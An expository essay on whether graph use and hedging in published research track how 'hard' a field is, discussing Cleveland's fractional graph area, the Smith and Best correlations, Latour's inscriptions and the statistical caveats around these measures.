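# Graph Use and Hedging Language as Signs of How Hard a Research Field Is

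## What a hard field is, and how its writing might show it

Some scholars have treated graph use and hedging language in published research as signs of how hard a field is. English speakers who call physics and chemistry hard sciences, and sociology and political science soft ones, usually mean that the hard ones are more exact and more settled, with new results building on old ones. "Hard" has that sense here, rather than meaning difficult. Smith, Best and colleagues (2000), in *Scientific Graphs and the Hierarchy of the Sciences*, found that harder disciplines use more graphs. In *Disciplines and Discourses*, the linguist Ken Hyland counted hedges, words such as "may" or "suggests" that hold back full commitment to a claim, and found that writers in soft fields use more of them. Such counts are easy to make because they don't require following a paper's argument, but that also makes them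 a little suspect. They might reflect how far researchers agree, or only how people in the field have learned to write.

The historian of science Steven Shapin (2022), in *Hard science, soft science*, traces the terms "hard science" and "soft science" to the United States in the decades around the Second World War. One of the earliest modern uses he found is a 1945 comment by Gano Dunn, an engineer, who called the mathematical, physical and biological sciences "hard" because they predict results exactly. Later writers preferred other tests, such as controlled experiment, reproducible findings, or the speed at which a field changes. Shapin sees little coherence among these tests, but the ordering stayed the same, with physics near one end and sociology near the other, and so did the belief that the physics end is the good one. People often used the terms when arguing over which disciplines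 the US government should fund.

### Four meanings of "hard"

In the graph studies, a field's hardness is how far people see it as rigorous, cumulative and settled. Researchers measure this by asking people to rate disciplines and averaging the answers. The ratings are very consistent. Evans, Gomez and McFarland (2016), in *Measuring Paradigmaticness of Disciplines Using Text*, note that physicists and sociologists alike put physics and chemistry at the top and sociology and political science at the bottom. However, people can agree on a field's reputation without knowing much about its research.

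Codification is the extent to which researchers have condensed what they know into compact, shared theory. The term comes from the sociologists Harriet Zuckerman and Robert Merton, who in 1972 defined it as "the consolidation of empirical knowledge into succinct and interdependent theoretical formulations". Students in a codified field can derive a great deal from a few principles, while students in a less codified one have to learn a mass of facts and small theories. Zuckerman and Merton concluded that experience should count for more in less codified fields, and that young researchers should find it easier to make significant contributions in codified ones. In *The Quality of Scientific Scholarship and the "Graying" of the Academic Profession*, Oromaner (1981) describes how the sociologist Stephen Cole tested this and found little support, since physicists and sociologists made their first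 significant contribution at about the same age. Codification might not affect careers in that way, or the test might have been poor, because Cole judged the quality of work largely by citations and, as Oromaner objects, the most cited work may not be the most original.

Consensus is how far researchers in a field agree on findings, methods and what counts as good work. It doesn't always accompany codification. Anatomists agree on the bones of the hand without a theory that would let them derive the list, and physicists share the equations of quantum mechanics but disagree about what the equations describe. Fanelli and Glänzel (2013), in *Bibliometric Evidence for a Hierarchy of the Sciences*, nonetheless treat consensus as the idea on which all definitions of hard science converge. That seems too simple, partly because the level of consensus may vary within a discipline. Cole separated a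 discipline's core, the knowledge in its textbooks, from its research frontier, where people are still judging new work. Physics has a larger and more solid core than sociology, but Cole found that physicists agreed with one another no more than sociologists did at the frontier. Nearly all counts of graphs and hedges come from research articles, which report work at the frontier but rely on the core for methods and assumptions.

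The fourth meaning comes from a classification of disciplines. In the 1980s the education researcher Tony Becher interviewed 221 British and American academics across twelve subjects and classified the disciplines as hard or soft and as pure or applied. Trowler (2014) defines these terms in *Academic Tribes and Territories*. Hard disciplines have well-developed theory and findings that accumulate and generalise, whereas soft ones have unclear boundaries and loosely defined problems. Pure disciplines regulate themselves, while applied ones deal with practical problems and answer in part to outsiders, such as the professional bodies that license engineers. Physics is therefore hard and pure, engineering hard and applied, and sociology soft and pure.

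Like the ratings, the boxes come from people's judgments, though they look more objective. Becher built on a 1973 scheme by the psychologist Anthony Biglan. According to the encyclopedia entry *Academic Disciplines*, Biglan derived it from how similar subjects seemed to the staff of one public university and one liberal arts college. Simpson (2015), in *The Surprising Persistence of Biglan's Classification Scheme*, calls the evidence for the scheme weak because few researchers have tried to validate it, and those who did used small samples, almost all of them American.

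How economics is classified depends on what "hard" means. Becher put it among the hard, applied disciplines. In an early study of the hard–soft distinction, published in 1967, the sociologist Norman Storer called it medium-hard, alongside botany and zoology. Fanelli and Glänzel count it as a social science, on the soft side of all biology. Evans and colleagues measured how much the most common words in each discipline's abstracts stay the same from one three-year period to the next, and found economics more stable than biology. So a claim that some feature of writing "tracks hardness" is incomplete unless it specifies which meaning of hardness it uses. The graph studies mostly use ratings, while Hyland compares a group of hard disciplines with a group of soft ones.

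### Kuhn and the field without a paradigm

The usual explanation of why some fields reach consensus and others do not comes from Thomas Kuhn's 1962 book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. A paradigm, in Kuhn's sense, is a guiding set of theories, methods and questions that researchers take from an earlier achievement, as physicists did from Newton's *Principia*. Once they have one, they stop arguing about foundations and work on detailed problems. Before that, in what Kuhn called the pre-paradigm stage, rival schools keep reopening the basic questions. Kuhn came to the idea after a year among behavioural scientists at Stanford, who openly disagreed about which problems and methods were legitimate. According to Shapin, Kuhn doubted that natural scientists had firmer answers to such questions, even though they did not fight about them. On this account, a field can reach consensus for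 reasons other than being right.

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals and keep to the limits that people intend. Some people describe the field as pre-paradigmatic. Its researchers do not agree on what the central problem is or what would count as solving it. Some develop mathematical theories of agents, others run training experiments on existing models, and what one group regards as progress can look to another like work on the wrong problem. The description seems reasonable, but "pre-" suggests that a paradigm is coming. Dunn had a similar expectation as early as 1945, that the soft sciences would harden.

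### From agreement to the page, and back

A text marker is a countable feature of published writing that someone uses as a sign of something about the field. Each marker rests on a causal explanation. Kuhn's work, for instance, suggests that texts should be shorter in fields where researchers share their foundations, because an author need not go over them again. Evans and colleagues report that ranking disciplines by the average length of their dissertations and dissertation abstracts comes close to the conventional order. Fanelli and Glänzel gathered explanations for a set of markers. For example, authors in fields with less consensus should cite more books and older work, and draw on more scattered sources, because they have more to justify. In 28,893 papers from twelve disciplines, nearly all published in January 2012 or in a journal's first issue of that year, biology fell between the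 physical and the social sciences on most of the features, as they had predicted.

Agreement in a field may affect how its articles are written, but a reader has to infer the agreement from the writing. Even if agreement makes articles shorter, a short article is evidence of agreement only to the extent that short articles are more common in fields that agree than in fields that don't. Anything else that shortens articles can remove that difference.

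One of the best-known markers of a hard field also depends on how fast the field is growing. In 1970 Derek de Solla Price, a physicist turned historian of science, proposed measuring hardness by the share of a paper's references that are less than about five years old. He reasoned that researchers who settle their questions can leave the old literature behind. The scores fitted the usual ranking of fields: 60 to 70 per cent in physics and biochemistry, 40 to 45 in American sociology, and under 20 in history. But if the number of publications grows at a steady yearly rate *g*, the share from the last five years is about 1 − e^(−5*g*). That gives 14 per cent for growth of 3 per cent a year, 39 for growth of 10 and 63 for growth of 20. At the highest of these rates, references picked at random would score about as high as those in physics, so a young, fast-growing field will look hard on this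 index whatever its researchers think of one another's work. Later work by Cole and others, which Evans and colleagues cite, traced Price's results to such differences in growth.

Graphs and hedges have their own rival causes, and at least six deserve a test:

- **Type of data.** An instrument that records thousands of readings produces material for a graph, and an archive of letters mostly does not.
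- **Research method.** Experimenters, interviewers and theorists have different things to report, even when they agree about everything.
- **Article length.** Ten extra pages of discussion reduce the share of an article that its graphs take up, though the graphs have not changed.
- **Journal rules.** Editors can limit the number of figures or discourage certain wordings.
- **Language background.** People who learned to write in different languages may hedge differently in English.
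- **Imitation.** Hyland observes that the label "scientific" carries prestige and that softer areas of inquiry have copied the scientific way of arguing, so a field could pick up the look of physics without the agreement.

Several of these work through genre convention, a shared habit about how a type of text is written, which can persist whatever the state of knowledge. For example, besides tables, graphs and equations, Storer looked at how journals print authors' names, and found that hard-science papers tended to give initials where soft-science papers gave full first names. Storer took the initials as a sign of impersonality, which was supposed to go with objectivity. That may be right, but an editor could change the house style without changing how much physicists agree with one another.

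Fanelli and Glänzel argue that such markers are not all convention. If disciplines could write as they liked, they say, the prestige of physics should have made most of them resemble astrophysics by now, but they don't. This counts against the view that imitation explains everything. It counts less against the view that imitation explains some of the differences, or that disciplines inherited different habits and kept them. In their own results, the marker they thought most likely to reflect mere style, the use of "I" and "we" in abstracts, fitted their gradual hierarchy worst and came closest to a plain split between natural and social science. Hedges seem more like pronouns than like reference lists, so we should probably expect convention to affect them strongly.

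### Whether the measure captures the thing

The general question is whether a measure captures what its users say it captures, which psychologists call construct validity. A mathematics test made up of wordy problems partly measures reading. Even if its scores are perfectly repeatable and correlate with mathematical ability across a school, they will understate the ability of a pupil who can do the sums but reads slowly.

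If graph use rises with a field's rated hardness, that supports using it as a measure of reputation. To show that it also measures consensus, someone would have to compare it with agreement observed in some other way, such as whether two referees reach the same verdict on one manuscript. Evans and colleagues compute a score they call consensus from how far a discipline's vocabulary concentrates in a few words, and they are encouraged that it reproduces the familiar ranking of fields by hardness. But when Cole examined how researchers evaluated one another's new work at the frontier, that ranking largely disappeared. If Cole was right, a text marker that matches the ranking perfectly might reflect a field's textbooks or reputation, and be little evidence of whether its active researchers agree.

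### Why a pattern across disciplines may not hold inside one

Even a valid measure of disciplines can mislead about anything smaller than a discipline. For example, people who type fast tend to make fewer mistakes than people who type slowly, because fast typists have had more practice. But a given typist who speeds up will usually make more mistakes, because of haste. Statisticians call the mistake of inferring one pattern from the other the ecological fallacy.

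A pattern across disciplines may not hold within them. Physicists print more graphs than sociologists, but within sociology, the articles with more graphs could come from the specialties with more agreement or just from the ones with more numerical data. Averaging can also make a relation look tighter than it is. Individual papers vary enormously, and reducing a discipline to a single average removes most of that variation, so a near-perfect correlation among seven disciplines is compatible with a weak one among seven thousand papers.

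Trowler writes that the hard and soft categories make sense in a broad view but begin to fail on closer inspection, when the divisions within disciplines become obvious. Fanelli and Glänzel, who defend the hierarchy, expect to find some soft fields within physics and biology and see no reason why the social sciences should not have high-consensus fields. However, Smith and colleagues found the same link between graphs and hardness across ten specialties within psychology, so the pattern holds at least one level below whole disciplines. Those ten data points are also averages. They give some support for comparing specialties, but very little for judging how settled a single paper's subject is by counting its graphs.

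## Measuring the page area given to graphs

The standard measure of graph use comes from William Cleveland, a statistician at Bell Laboratories. In *Graphs in Scientific Publications* (1984), Cleveland surveyed 57 journals in the natural, mathematical and social sciences and measured the share of their page area given to graphs. He assumed that researchers print a graph only if they consider it central to what they report. That was reasonable in 1984, when every figure took up paper that the author could have used for text.

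Cleveland counted a figure as a graph if it had a scale and showed quantities. Plots of temperature against pressure and bar charts of incomes are graphs by this rule. Circuit diagrams and photographs of fossils aren't, because readers can't get values from them. Tables don't count either, even when their numbers would make a good graph.

### The formula

Fractional graph area is the area of an article's graphs divided by the total area of its pages. For an article with *n* pages of area *P*, and *k* graphs with areas *a*₁ to *a*ₖ:

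fractional graph area = (*a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *a*ₖ) / (*n* × *P*)

Suppose an article has ten pages of 500 square centimetres each and three graphs of 100 square centimetres each. The graphs cover 300 of the 5,000 square centimetres, so the fractional graph area is 0.06, or 6 per cent.

Multiplying the graphs per page (0.3) by the share of a page that an average graph fills (0.2) also gives the share of page area used for graphs. Cleveland found that journals differed mainly in how many graphs they printed and much less in the size of each graph. Counting only graphs per page would therefore probably rank the journals in much the same order.

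The exact values depend on what counts as page area and what counts as part of a graph. If margins are excluded and the printed part of each page is 400 square centimetres, the value in the example rises from 0.06 to 0.075. It rises again if captions count as part of the graph. These choices matter little when one team applies the same rule to every journal, but they make small differences between the values from separate studies hard to interpret.

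A journal's figure also depends on how its articles are averaged. If a journal has one five-page article at 0.20 and one twenty-page article at 0.02, the mean of the two is 0.11. Dividing the total graph area by the total page area gives 0.056, because the longer article has more weight.

### What Cleveland found

The fraction of page area given to graphs ranged from 0 to 0.31 across the journals. The natural science journals printed far more graphs than the others. *Graph use in psychology and other sciences* (Best, Smith and Stubbs, 2001) reports that journals of animal behaviour devote about one-sixth of their page space to graphs, which is close to the level in biology and physics.

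Social science journals gave little of their page area to graphs, but many of them printed large amounts of observational data. Cleveland concluded that natural and social scientists differed more in how they presented data than in how much they had. This weakens a rival explanation, that soft fields use fewer graphs because they have nothing to plot, but doesn't rule it out, since some kinds of data are much easier to plot than others.

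Article length is another rival explanation for the gap between physics and sociology. If the article in the example had thirty pages and the same three graphs, its value would drop from 0.06 to 0.02, so longer articles could explain a threefold difference between two fields. But an article would have to be about eight times as long, with no extra graphs, for its value to drop from one-sixth to 0.02. Length probably contributes to the gap but is unlikely to explain most of it.

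The mathematical journals also had low values, which is a bigger problem for using graphs to measure hardness. Mathematics has about as good a claim as any field to be rigorous, cumulative and settled. Mathematicians rarely disagree for long about whether a proof is correct, and they still use theorems from antiquity. But proofs produce no measurements, and mathematical diagrams usually have no scale. A low fractional graph area can therefore mean either that a field is soft or that its results aren't the kind people plot, so at best the measure compares fields that collect data.

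### Asking psychologists which sciences are hard

Cleveland measured graph use but had no measure of hardness to compare it with, which Smith and colleagues supplied. Philosophers had tried to separate hard from soft science by abstract principles, and sociologists by levels of consensus, both with limited success, so Smith's team looked at what scientists included in their publications. They took the idea from the sociologist Bruno Latour, who held that graphs are central to the persuasive power of science.

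Smith's team asked psychology faculty and graduate students to rate how hard each discipline was on a 10-point scale. They compared the average ratings with Cleveland's values for seven disciplines: physics, chemistry, biology, medicine, psychology, economics and sociology. Physics got the highest rating and sociology the lowest. The correlation between rated hardness and fractional graph area was 0.97, where 1 would mean the seven points lay exactly on a straight line.

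They repeated the comparison within psychology. Across ten subfields, the correlation between rated hardness and graph area was 0.93. In *Behavioral Neuroscience*, a journal at the biological end of psychology, graphs took up 12% of the page area, not far below the one-sixth that Best gives for animal behaviour. Psychologists who study rat brains seem to be closer to biologists than to counselling psychologists in their use of graphs.

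The result within psychology may be the more useful of the two, although the correlation is slightly lower. Physics and sociology differ in almost everything, including subject matter, instruments, article length and researchers' training. Psychologists take many of the same courses and often publish with the same few publishers under similar formatting rules. These similarities make some rival explanations less plausible, but differences in type of data and research method could still explain the result.

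Best also reports that the pattern across psychology's subfields holds in textbooks, which cover a field's core rather than its frontier. Journal editors' limits on figures are unlikely to explain the pattern in textbooks. But textbook authors may copy their graphs from journal articles, which would make the textbooks weaker evidence than they seem.

### Tables run the other way

In a 2002 article, *Constructing Knowledge*, Smith, Best and colleagues found that the softer a subfield of psychology was, the more its authors used tables and significance tests. A significance test calculates how often chance alone would produce a result at least as large as the one observed. Smith, Best and colleagues were testing whether hard subfields use more graphs just because they are more quantitative. If that were the reason, hard subfields should also have used more tables and significance tests.

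So soft psychology doesn't lack numbers. Tables could take up less space where graphs take up more partly because both share the same pages, but that effect is small. If graphs grow from 0.01 to 0.12 of an article and everything else shrinks in proportion, tables that filled 0.10 still fill about 0.09.

The authors themselves think researchers in soft subfields choose a different way to represent evidence. Best attributes part of the variation in graph use since the early nineteenth century to some fields' growing reliance on inferential statistics, which include significance tests. A researcher taught to treat a *p*-value below 0.05 as the result has less reason to draw a curve. If that is right, graph use within psychology depends partly on what statistics teachers taught, a convention that could change without any new agreement about how the mind works.

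The 2002 result could also reflect the kind of data each subfield collects. A personality researcher who correlates thirty questionnaire scales with one another gets 435 correlations, which fit in a table but don't suit a line graph. Someone who measures how quickly a rat presses a lever after different doses of a drug gets data that can be plotted as a curve. Both studies are quantitative, but they call for different displays. To separate the effect of habit from that of the data, someone would have to compare subfields that collect the same kind of data and see whether the harder one still prints more graphs.

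### How much seven points can show

A correlation of 0.97 is extraordinarily high for social research, but it is based on only seven disciplines. The usual way to put a confidence interval around a correlation is to transform it to *z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)), which here gives 2.09. The standard error of *z* is 1/√(*N* − 3), where *N* is the number of data points, so it is 0.5 for seven disciplines. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction and transforming back gives a 95 per cent interval from about 0.80 to 0.996. The same calculation for the ten subfields gives an interval from about 0.72 to 0.98.

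Even the low ends of the intervals are strong correlations, so luck is a poor explanation. Seven disciplines can be ordered in 5,040 ways, and very few of those orders would match the order of the ratings this well. However, the intervals treat the disciplines as a random sample from a larger population. The disciplines were not chosen at random, and a different choice could change the result.

Mathematics isn't among the seven disciplines, and including it would probably weaken the correlation. Suppose the seven are spread about evenly on both measures, with a correlation of 0.97. Adding an eighth discipline that raters consider as hard as the hardest and that prints as few graphs as the softest would lower the correlation to about 0.54. This eighth discipline is hypothetical, but Cleveland's low values for real mathematical journals suggest that it is a fair stand-in for mathematics. One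 could reply that the claim was only ever about empirical sciences, which seems fine as long as whoever uses the measure says so and doesn't apply it to a field where many papers consist of proofs or conceptual argument.

A high correlation can also come from two clumps of points with no pattern inside either. For example, four natural sciences could have hardness ratings of 7, 8, 8 and 9 and graph areas of 0.16, 0.14, 0.18 and 0.16, while three social sciences could have ratings of 3, 4 and 5 and graph areas of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.02. Hardness would be uncorrelated with graph area within each group, but the correlation across all seven would be 0.91, which is inside the interval around 0.97. So the seven disciplines alone can't establish that graph use rises smoothly with hardness, and they might show little more than that natural scientists print more graphs than social scientists. The ten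 psychology subfields make a smooth rise more plausible.

Averaging by discipline can hide much of the variation among articles. As an invented example, suppose the averages for the seven disciplines run evenly from 0.01 to 0.17, and individual articles vary around their discipline's average with a standard deviation of 0.10. That spread is plausible if many articles have no graphs and a few give a third of their page area to them. The correlation between a discipline's hardness and its average graph area can still be 0.97, but the correlation between the discipline's hardness and the graph area of individual articles is then only about 0.46. Hardness therefore accounts for about a fifth of the variation among articles.

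A field's result can depend on which journals are measured. Kubina, Kostewicz and Datchuk (2008), in *An initial survey of fractional graph and table area in behavioral journals*, measured 11 journals of behaviour analysis, the branch of psychology that studies how consequences shape what people and animals do. Taken together, the journals fell within Cleveland's range for the social sciences, but the most established ones alone fell within the range for the natural sciences. Journals with fewer graphs generally had more tables, as Smith and Best had also found.

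Behaviour analysts have a special reason to print graphs. Many of them study a few subjects intensively and judge whether a treatment worked by looking at a plot of each subject's behaviour over time, where other psychologists would use a significance test. The field's leading journals might show its true level, but a high value for them could reflect this method more than how settled the field is.

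### The trouble with the ratings

The hardness ratings all came from psychologists, a weakness that adding more disciplines wouldn't fix. This may not matter much for the order of the disciplines, since physicists and sociologists put the same fields at the top and bottom. It matters more for the distances between the disciplines' ratings, which also affect the correlation, and for where psychologists place their own discipline.

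People may judge a field's hardness partly by how its papers look. If raters consider a field hard because they remember its articles being full of graphs, then a correlation between hardness and graph area is partly a correlation between graph area and people's memory of it. This circularity seems most likely within psychology, where the raters had probably read articles from many of the subfields. Few of them would have read much in physics journals, so their ratings of physics presumably came from school, textbooks and general reputation, though school physics has plenty of graphs too.

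Evidence from outside the graph studies suggests that the ratings reflect more than appearance. The psychologist Simonton built a composite measure of scientific status and checked it against five other indicators, including rated hardness, how often lecturers stumble over their words, how recent a field's citations are, and how old scientists are when they receive a Nobel Prize. The measures reflected a single dimension that put physics first, then chemistry, biology, psychology and sociology. Graph use doesn't determine laureates' ages, so the ratings must pick up something besides graphs.

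That something could still be reputation. Simonton's result also counts a little against placing psychology among the social sciences, since psychology came out much closer to biology than to sociology.

Researchers could test the circularity directly and fairly easily by giving raters articles with the figures removed, or plain-text descriptions of each subfield's findings, and asking how rigorous and settled the work seems. If the ratings still followed graph area, appearance could not be the whole explanation. Asking separately how rigorous a field is and how far its members agree would also help, because a single rating of "hardness" leaves each rater to decide which of these questions to answer.

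### Counting charts by machine

Measuring graphs by hand is slow, which is one reason the samples are small. Software can now find charts in far more papers than a team could measure by hand, but the programs built so far mostly record something other than area.

In *Replacing bar graphs of continuous data with more informative graphics*, Riedel, Schulz and colleagues (2022) built a tool called Barzooka and ran it on 227,998 open-access papers published from 2010 to 2020. They took about 1,000 papers per year from each of 23 fields, mostly biomedical. Barzooka turns each page into an image, and a neural network trained on hand-labelled pages detects which of nine chart types the page contains. The tool then combines the page results to record which chart types appear in each paper.

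Counting the papers that contain a bar chart, unlike measuring fractional graph area, ignores how much space the charts take up. A ten-page paper with one bar chart the size of a playing card counts the same as a ten-page paper with bar charts covering a quarter of every page. Once nearly every paper in two fields has at least one chart, the count can't separate the fields, even if one has five times as much graph area as the other.

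The tool is accurate for common charts and less so for rare ones. Riedel and colleagues checked it on 1,107 biology preprints that two people had also read. It found 92 per cent of the preprints that used bar graphs to show continuous measurements, and 94 per cent of those it flagged did use them. For violin plots, which draw the spread of the data as a curved outline, only 65 per cent of the flagged preprints had one. The human readers found 57 preprints with violin plots, while the tool would have reported about 78. Errors like that could make a field that hardly uses a chart type seem to use it more often than it does.

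The results are also a reason not to treat every chart as a sign of rigour. In 2020 the share of papers that used bar graphs for continuous data ranged from 4 to 58 per cent across the fields. Riedel and colleagues regard this as a misuse because a bar shows only a summary, such as the average, and very different sets of measurements can have the same average. The share was above 40 per cent in fields including biochemistry and genetics, as well as complementary and alternative medicine, but below 20 per cent in evolutionary biology. Few people would rate alternative medicine as harder than evolutionary biology. Its higher share more likely reflects the many papers in its journals that report laboratory tests of plant extracts in the format that pharmacologists use.

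Bar graphs are only one chart type, so this doesn't refute the link between hardness and total graph area. But it does point to a limitation of Cleveland's formula, which ignores how much data a graph shows. Half a page with two bars adds as much to fractional graph area as half a page with two hundred data points.

Other researchers have compared how figures look without measuring how much space they take. *Delineating Knowledge Domains in the Scientific Literature Using Visual Information* (2019) reports a "visual distance" between fields, based on how different their figures are. Fields that were close on this measure also tended to be close in their citations, so subdisciplines seem to have recognisable visual styles. But the measure only compares how fields illustrate their work, and doesn't show how hard or settled any field is.

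Repeating Cleveland's survey at this scale would require a program that outlines each graph, ignores photographs and diagrams, and adds up the graph areas. The program would give a value for every article, showing the spread within each discipline as well as the average. Researchers could then check whether the pattern across disciplines holds among articles of similar length that report similar kinds of data.

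## Why harder fields might print more graphs

Bruno Latour developed his explanation of why graphs matter so much in science after observing scientists in a California endocrinology laboratory for about two years in the mid-1970s. The staff injected rats, drew blood and fed samples into instruments to produce a curve on paper. From then on they talked about the curve and hardly mentioned the rats. Latour called such marks inscriptions, a term that also covers tables, photographs and equations.

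### How a graph might settle an argument

In *Drawing Things Together*, Latour starts from the problem that most of what scientists study is hard to show to other people. A hormone level rises and falls within minutes, and the animal may not survive the experiment. A curve preserves the rise and fall, and can fit months of work on half a page.

A graph on paper can also be sent to a colleague abroad, who sees the same curve as the researchers in the laboratory, even though the experiment itself can't be sent. When several curves share a scale, a researcher can lay one over another and notice a difference between this year's rats and last year's that wasn't visible in the animals themselves.

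The last step is that graphs make disagreement more expensive. A reader who doubts a sentence can just say so, but one who doubts a curve has to suggest what else could have produced it, and will eventually need a rival curve, which takes rats, instruments and salaries. Each side can answer with more inscriptions, so staying in the dispute gets more expensive and most people drop out. Eventually hardly anyone can afford to contest the surviving claim, and researchers start treating it as a fact.

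Latour adds that scientists who had to talk without their inscriptions "stuttered, hesitated and talked nonsense". This is weak support for the argument, since accountants might also struggle to talk about their work without their accounts. It suggests that scientists depend on their inscriptions, but for the argument to hold, the inscriptions must also persuade people who disagree.

If Latour is right, graphs are a cause of consensus as well as a sign of it. They would still work as a sign, because researchers in fields with many graphs would still tend to agree. But whether graphs cause agreement matters when graph use changes for some outside reason. Suppose a soft field's journals drop their limits on figures and its researchers start printing graphs because physicists do. The field's score would rise either way, but we should expect some agreement to follow after a few years only if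 graphs help produce it.

Harder fields might also print more graphs because their researchers already agree about measurement. A graph's readers have to accept the quantities on its axes. Chemists don't argue about whether temperature is a real quantity, but a sociologist who plots trust against social cohesion may need several pages to defend both scales before readers will consider the data. The graphs might in turn help researchers agree about findings. Comparing disciplines at a single date can't separate these effects.

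If graphs are as good at winning arguments as Latour claims, it is puzzling that people in soft fields, who have plenty of arguments to win, don't print more of them. Perhaps graphs wouldn't persuade their readers, who don't accept the scales. In that case, much of the persuasive power that Latour credits to graphs comes from earlier agreement about measurement.

The *American Psychologist* published two comments on the 2002 article about hard and soft psychology, one by Ahmed and Boisvert on visual aids in clinical practice and one by Friedman. Smith, Best and Stubbs (2003) replied to both in *Bolstering Science and Practice Through Graphism*. "Graphism" is their name for Latour's thesis that graphs are central to science, and the title presents it as a way to strengthen psychology.

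That is a causal claim, and the 2002 results don't establish it. They show that harder subfields print more graphs, but not that printing more would make a soft subfield harder. The advice could still be good for more modest reasons, such as that plots reveal errors in the data or that patients can follow a chart.

### Pictures, tables and equations

Latour's argument applies to inscriptions in general, so it predicts that harder fields should also use more of other kinds of display. Arsenault, Smith and Beauchamp tested this in *Visual Inscriptions in the Scientific Hierarchy* (2006) by surveying journals in seven disciplines. They found that illustrations other than graphs were also more common in the harder sciences, but tables and equations showed no systematic relation to hardness. They suggest that how scientific a discipline is may have more to do with how visual it is than with how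 mathematical it is.

Latour would expect the result for illustrations, but it has a more ordinary explanation. Photographs were most common in the biomedical fields, where researchers have tissue, cells and scans to photograph. An economist who studies inflation has nothing to photograph. Conceptual diagrams, which typically use boxes and arrows to show how an author thinks some ideas fit together, were most common in the soft sciences. This kind of illustration runs against the general pattern, but an author can draw it without having observed anything.

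The result for equations is harder to reconcile with Latour's theory. An equation is about as compact and portable as an inscription can be, and disputing one can take years of training. If those properties produce agreement, harder fields should print more equations. Graphs may instead persuade because people grasp them at a glance, which is close to what Arsenault and colleagues propose. That theory is narrower than Latour's and has more to do with visual perception than with how hard it is to disagree.

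Seven disciplines are also too few to rule out a relation. If the correlation between hardness and equations in such a sample were zero, the 95 per cent interval would still run from about −0.75 to 0.75, so there could be a fairly strong relation in either direction. For the same reason, the lack of a pattern for tables across whole disciplines might be real or might be noise. Within psychology, tables were more common in the softer subfields.

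### A larger survey with a less tidy result

The research that Smith began led to a much larger survey in 2021, of 2,467 articles from 92 journals. It covered biology, medicine, psychology, sociology, gerontology, criminology, and library and information science, and sampled issues every five years from 1980 to 2015. On average, tables took up 9.0 per cent of the page area, graphs 5.2 per cent and other illustrations 2.1 per cent.

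Psychology had the highest graph area, at 10.36 per cent, and criminology the lowest, at 1.64 per cent. Biology was at about 8.5 per cent. Biology and psychology both devoted significantly more space to graphs than sociology, gerontology and criminology did, which fits the earlier work. But psychology was also significantly above medicine, which people usually consider harder. The survey included no physics or chemistry, so it provides little evidence about the top of the hierarchy, where the original correlation had some of its most supportive data points.

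A field's measured graph area can depend heavily on what counts as a graph. Many library science articles contained architectural plans, presumably of library buildings. These plans have a scale and show quantities, so they counted as graphs under Cleveland's rule and raised the discipline's graph area, even though floor plans don't make librarianship more rigorous. A program that counts graphs automatically would need to handle such cases, as would anyone comparing a few fields with unusual subject matter.

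The disciplines overlapped widely, and the survey's statistics allow a rough estimate of how widely. For graphs and other illustrations combined, the *F* statistic, which compares the variation between disciplines with the variation within them, was 17.38, with 6 and 2,457 degrees of freedom. The share of all the variation among articles that lies between disciplines is then

(17.38 × 6) / (17.38 × 6 + 2,457) ≈ 0.04

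So knowing an article's discipline would account for only 4 per cent of the variation in how much of its space goes to pictures.

That figure is probably too low. The average share of space was 7.34 per cent, and the reported standard deviation was 21 percentage points. The largest possible standard deviation with that average is 26 points, which would require every article to be either all pictures or no pictures. Journal articles aren't like that, so a few extreme values or coding errors have probably inflated the variation within disciplines. Even so, the overlap between disciplines would have to be much smaller before anyone could judge a discipline's hardness from one article.

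A cruder measure separated the disciplines better. The researchers scored each article from 0 to 3 for how many of the three kinds of inscription (graphs, tables and other illustrations) it contained. Biology averaged 2.14 and criminology 0.92, and by the same calculation, differences between disciplines account for about 18 per cent of the variation. A single page full of photographs can't distort this score. But sociology averaged roughly 1.6, about level with medicine and psychology, and a measure of hardness should not place it there.

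Journals whose articles contained more kinds of inscription tended to have a higher h-index, a measure of how often other papers cite them. The correlation was 0.34 across the 92 journals, and the h-index had a correlation of 0.26 with the share of space given to graphs and illustrations. Persuasive displays might attract citations, as Latour would expect. But biologists may cite more papers and print more pictures than criminologists, which would produce a correlation across all the journals even if pictures had no effect on how often a paper is cited.

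### A field that draws its conclusions from graphs

The leading journals in behaviour analysis have about as much graph area as those in the natural sciences, but this is weaker support for Latour than it first appears. Graphs are the field's evidence, so its journals would print plenty of them even if its members agreed about very little. Its early results came from B. F. Skinner's cumulative records, lines on paper that showed every response an animal made. According to *A Critical Review of Line Graphs in Behavior Analytic Journals*, which surveyed 4,313 graphs from 11 journals, the discipline relies on graphs almost exclusively. Van Norman, Boorse and Klingbeil (2024) describe visual analysis as still the gold standard for deciding whether a treatment worked in an experiment on a single person.

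Kyonka, Mitchell and Bizo, in *Beyond inference by eye* (2019), examined 240 articles from the field's main experimental journal, 40 from each of six years between 1992 and 2017. The articles averaged 6.3 figures, and the figures averaged more than five panels, so a typical article contained about thirty plots.

Their review of earlier work found that people looking at the same plot of one subject's behaviour often disagree about what it shows, though they agree more if they have more training and recognised expertise. This finding is more awkward for Latour. His argument could still hold, because a field's consensus depends mostly on its experts. But the finding suggests that much of the agreement comes from training, and that when two readers interpret a curve differently, the curve has not made it hard for either of them to disagree.

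The same survey bears on Best's suggestion that significance tests have displaced graphs in some fields. Behaviour analysts have traditionally distrusted such tests, but 56 per cent of the articles reported at least one, and the proportion rose over the period. Articles with tests averaged 6.4 figures and articles without them 6.1, a difference that chance could easily explain. So tests don't seem to have displaced graphs in this journal. They may still do so in fields where readers don't expect to see the data plotted, since authors there can leave graphs out without objection.

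### Mathematics and the distrust of pictures

Cleveland's low values for mathematical journals already showed that a hard field can do without graphs. The history of mathematical diagrams is a bigger problem for Latour, because mathematicians once gave up pictures for the sake of rigour. In *Entering the valley of formalism*, Johansen and Pallavicini (2022) hand-counted the diagrams in 2,940 papers from three leading journals, sampled every five years from 1885 to 2015. Their definition of a diagram included any figure whose two-dimensional layout carried mathematical information, except tables and matrices. Most of these would not be graphs in Cleveland's sense.

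In 1905, 27 per cent of the papers had at least one diagram. The share was under 10 per cent in 1910 and 4 per cent by 1935. It began to recover around 1950 and reached 65 per cent in 2015.

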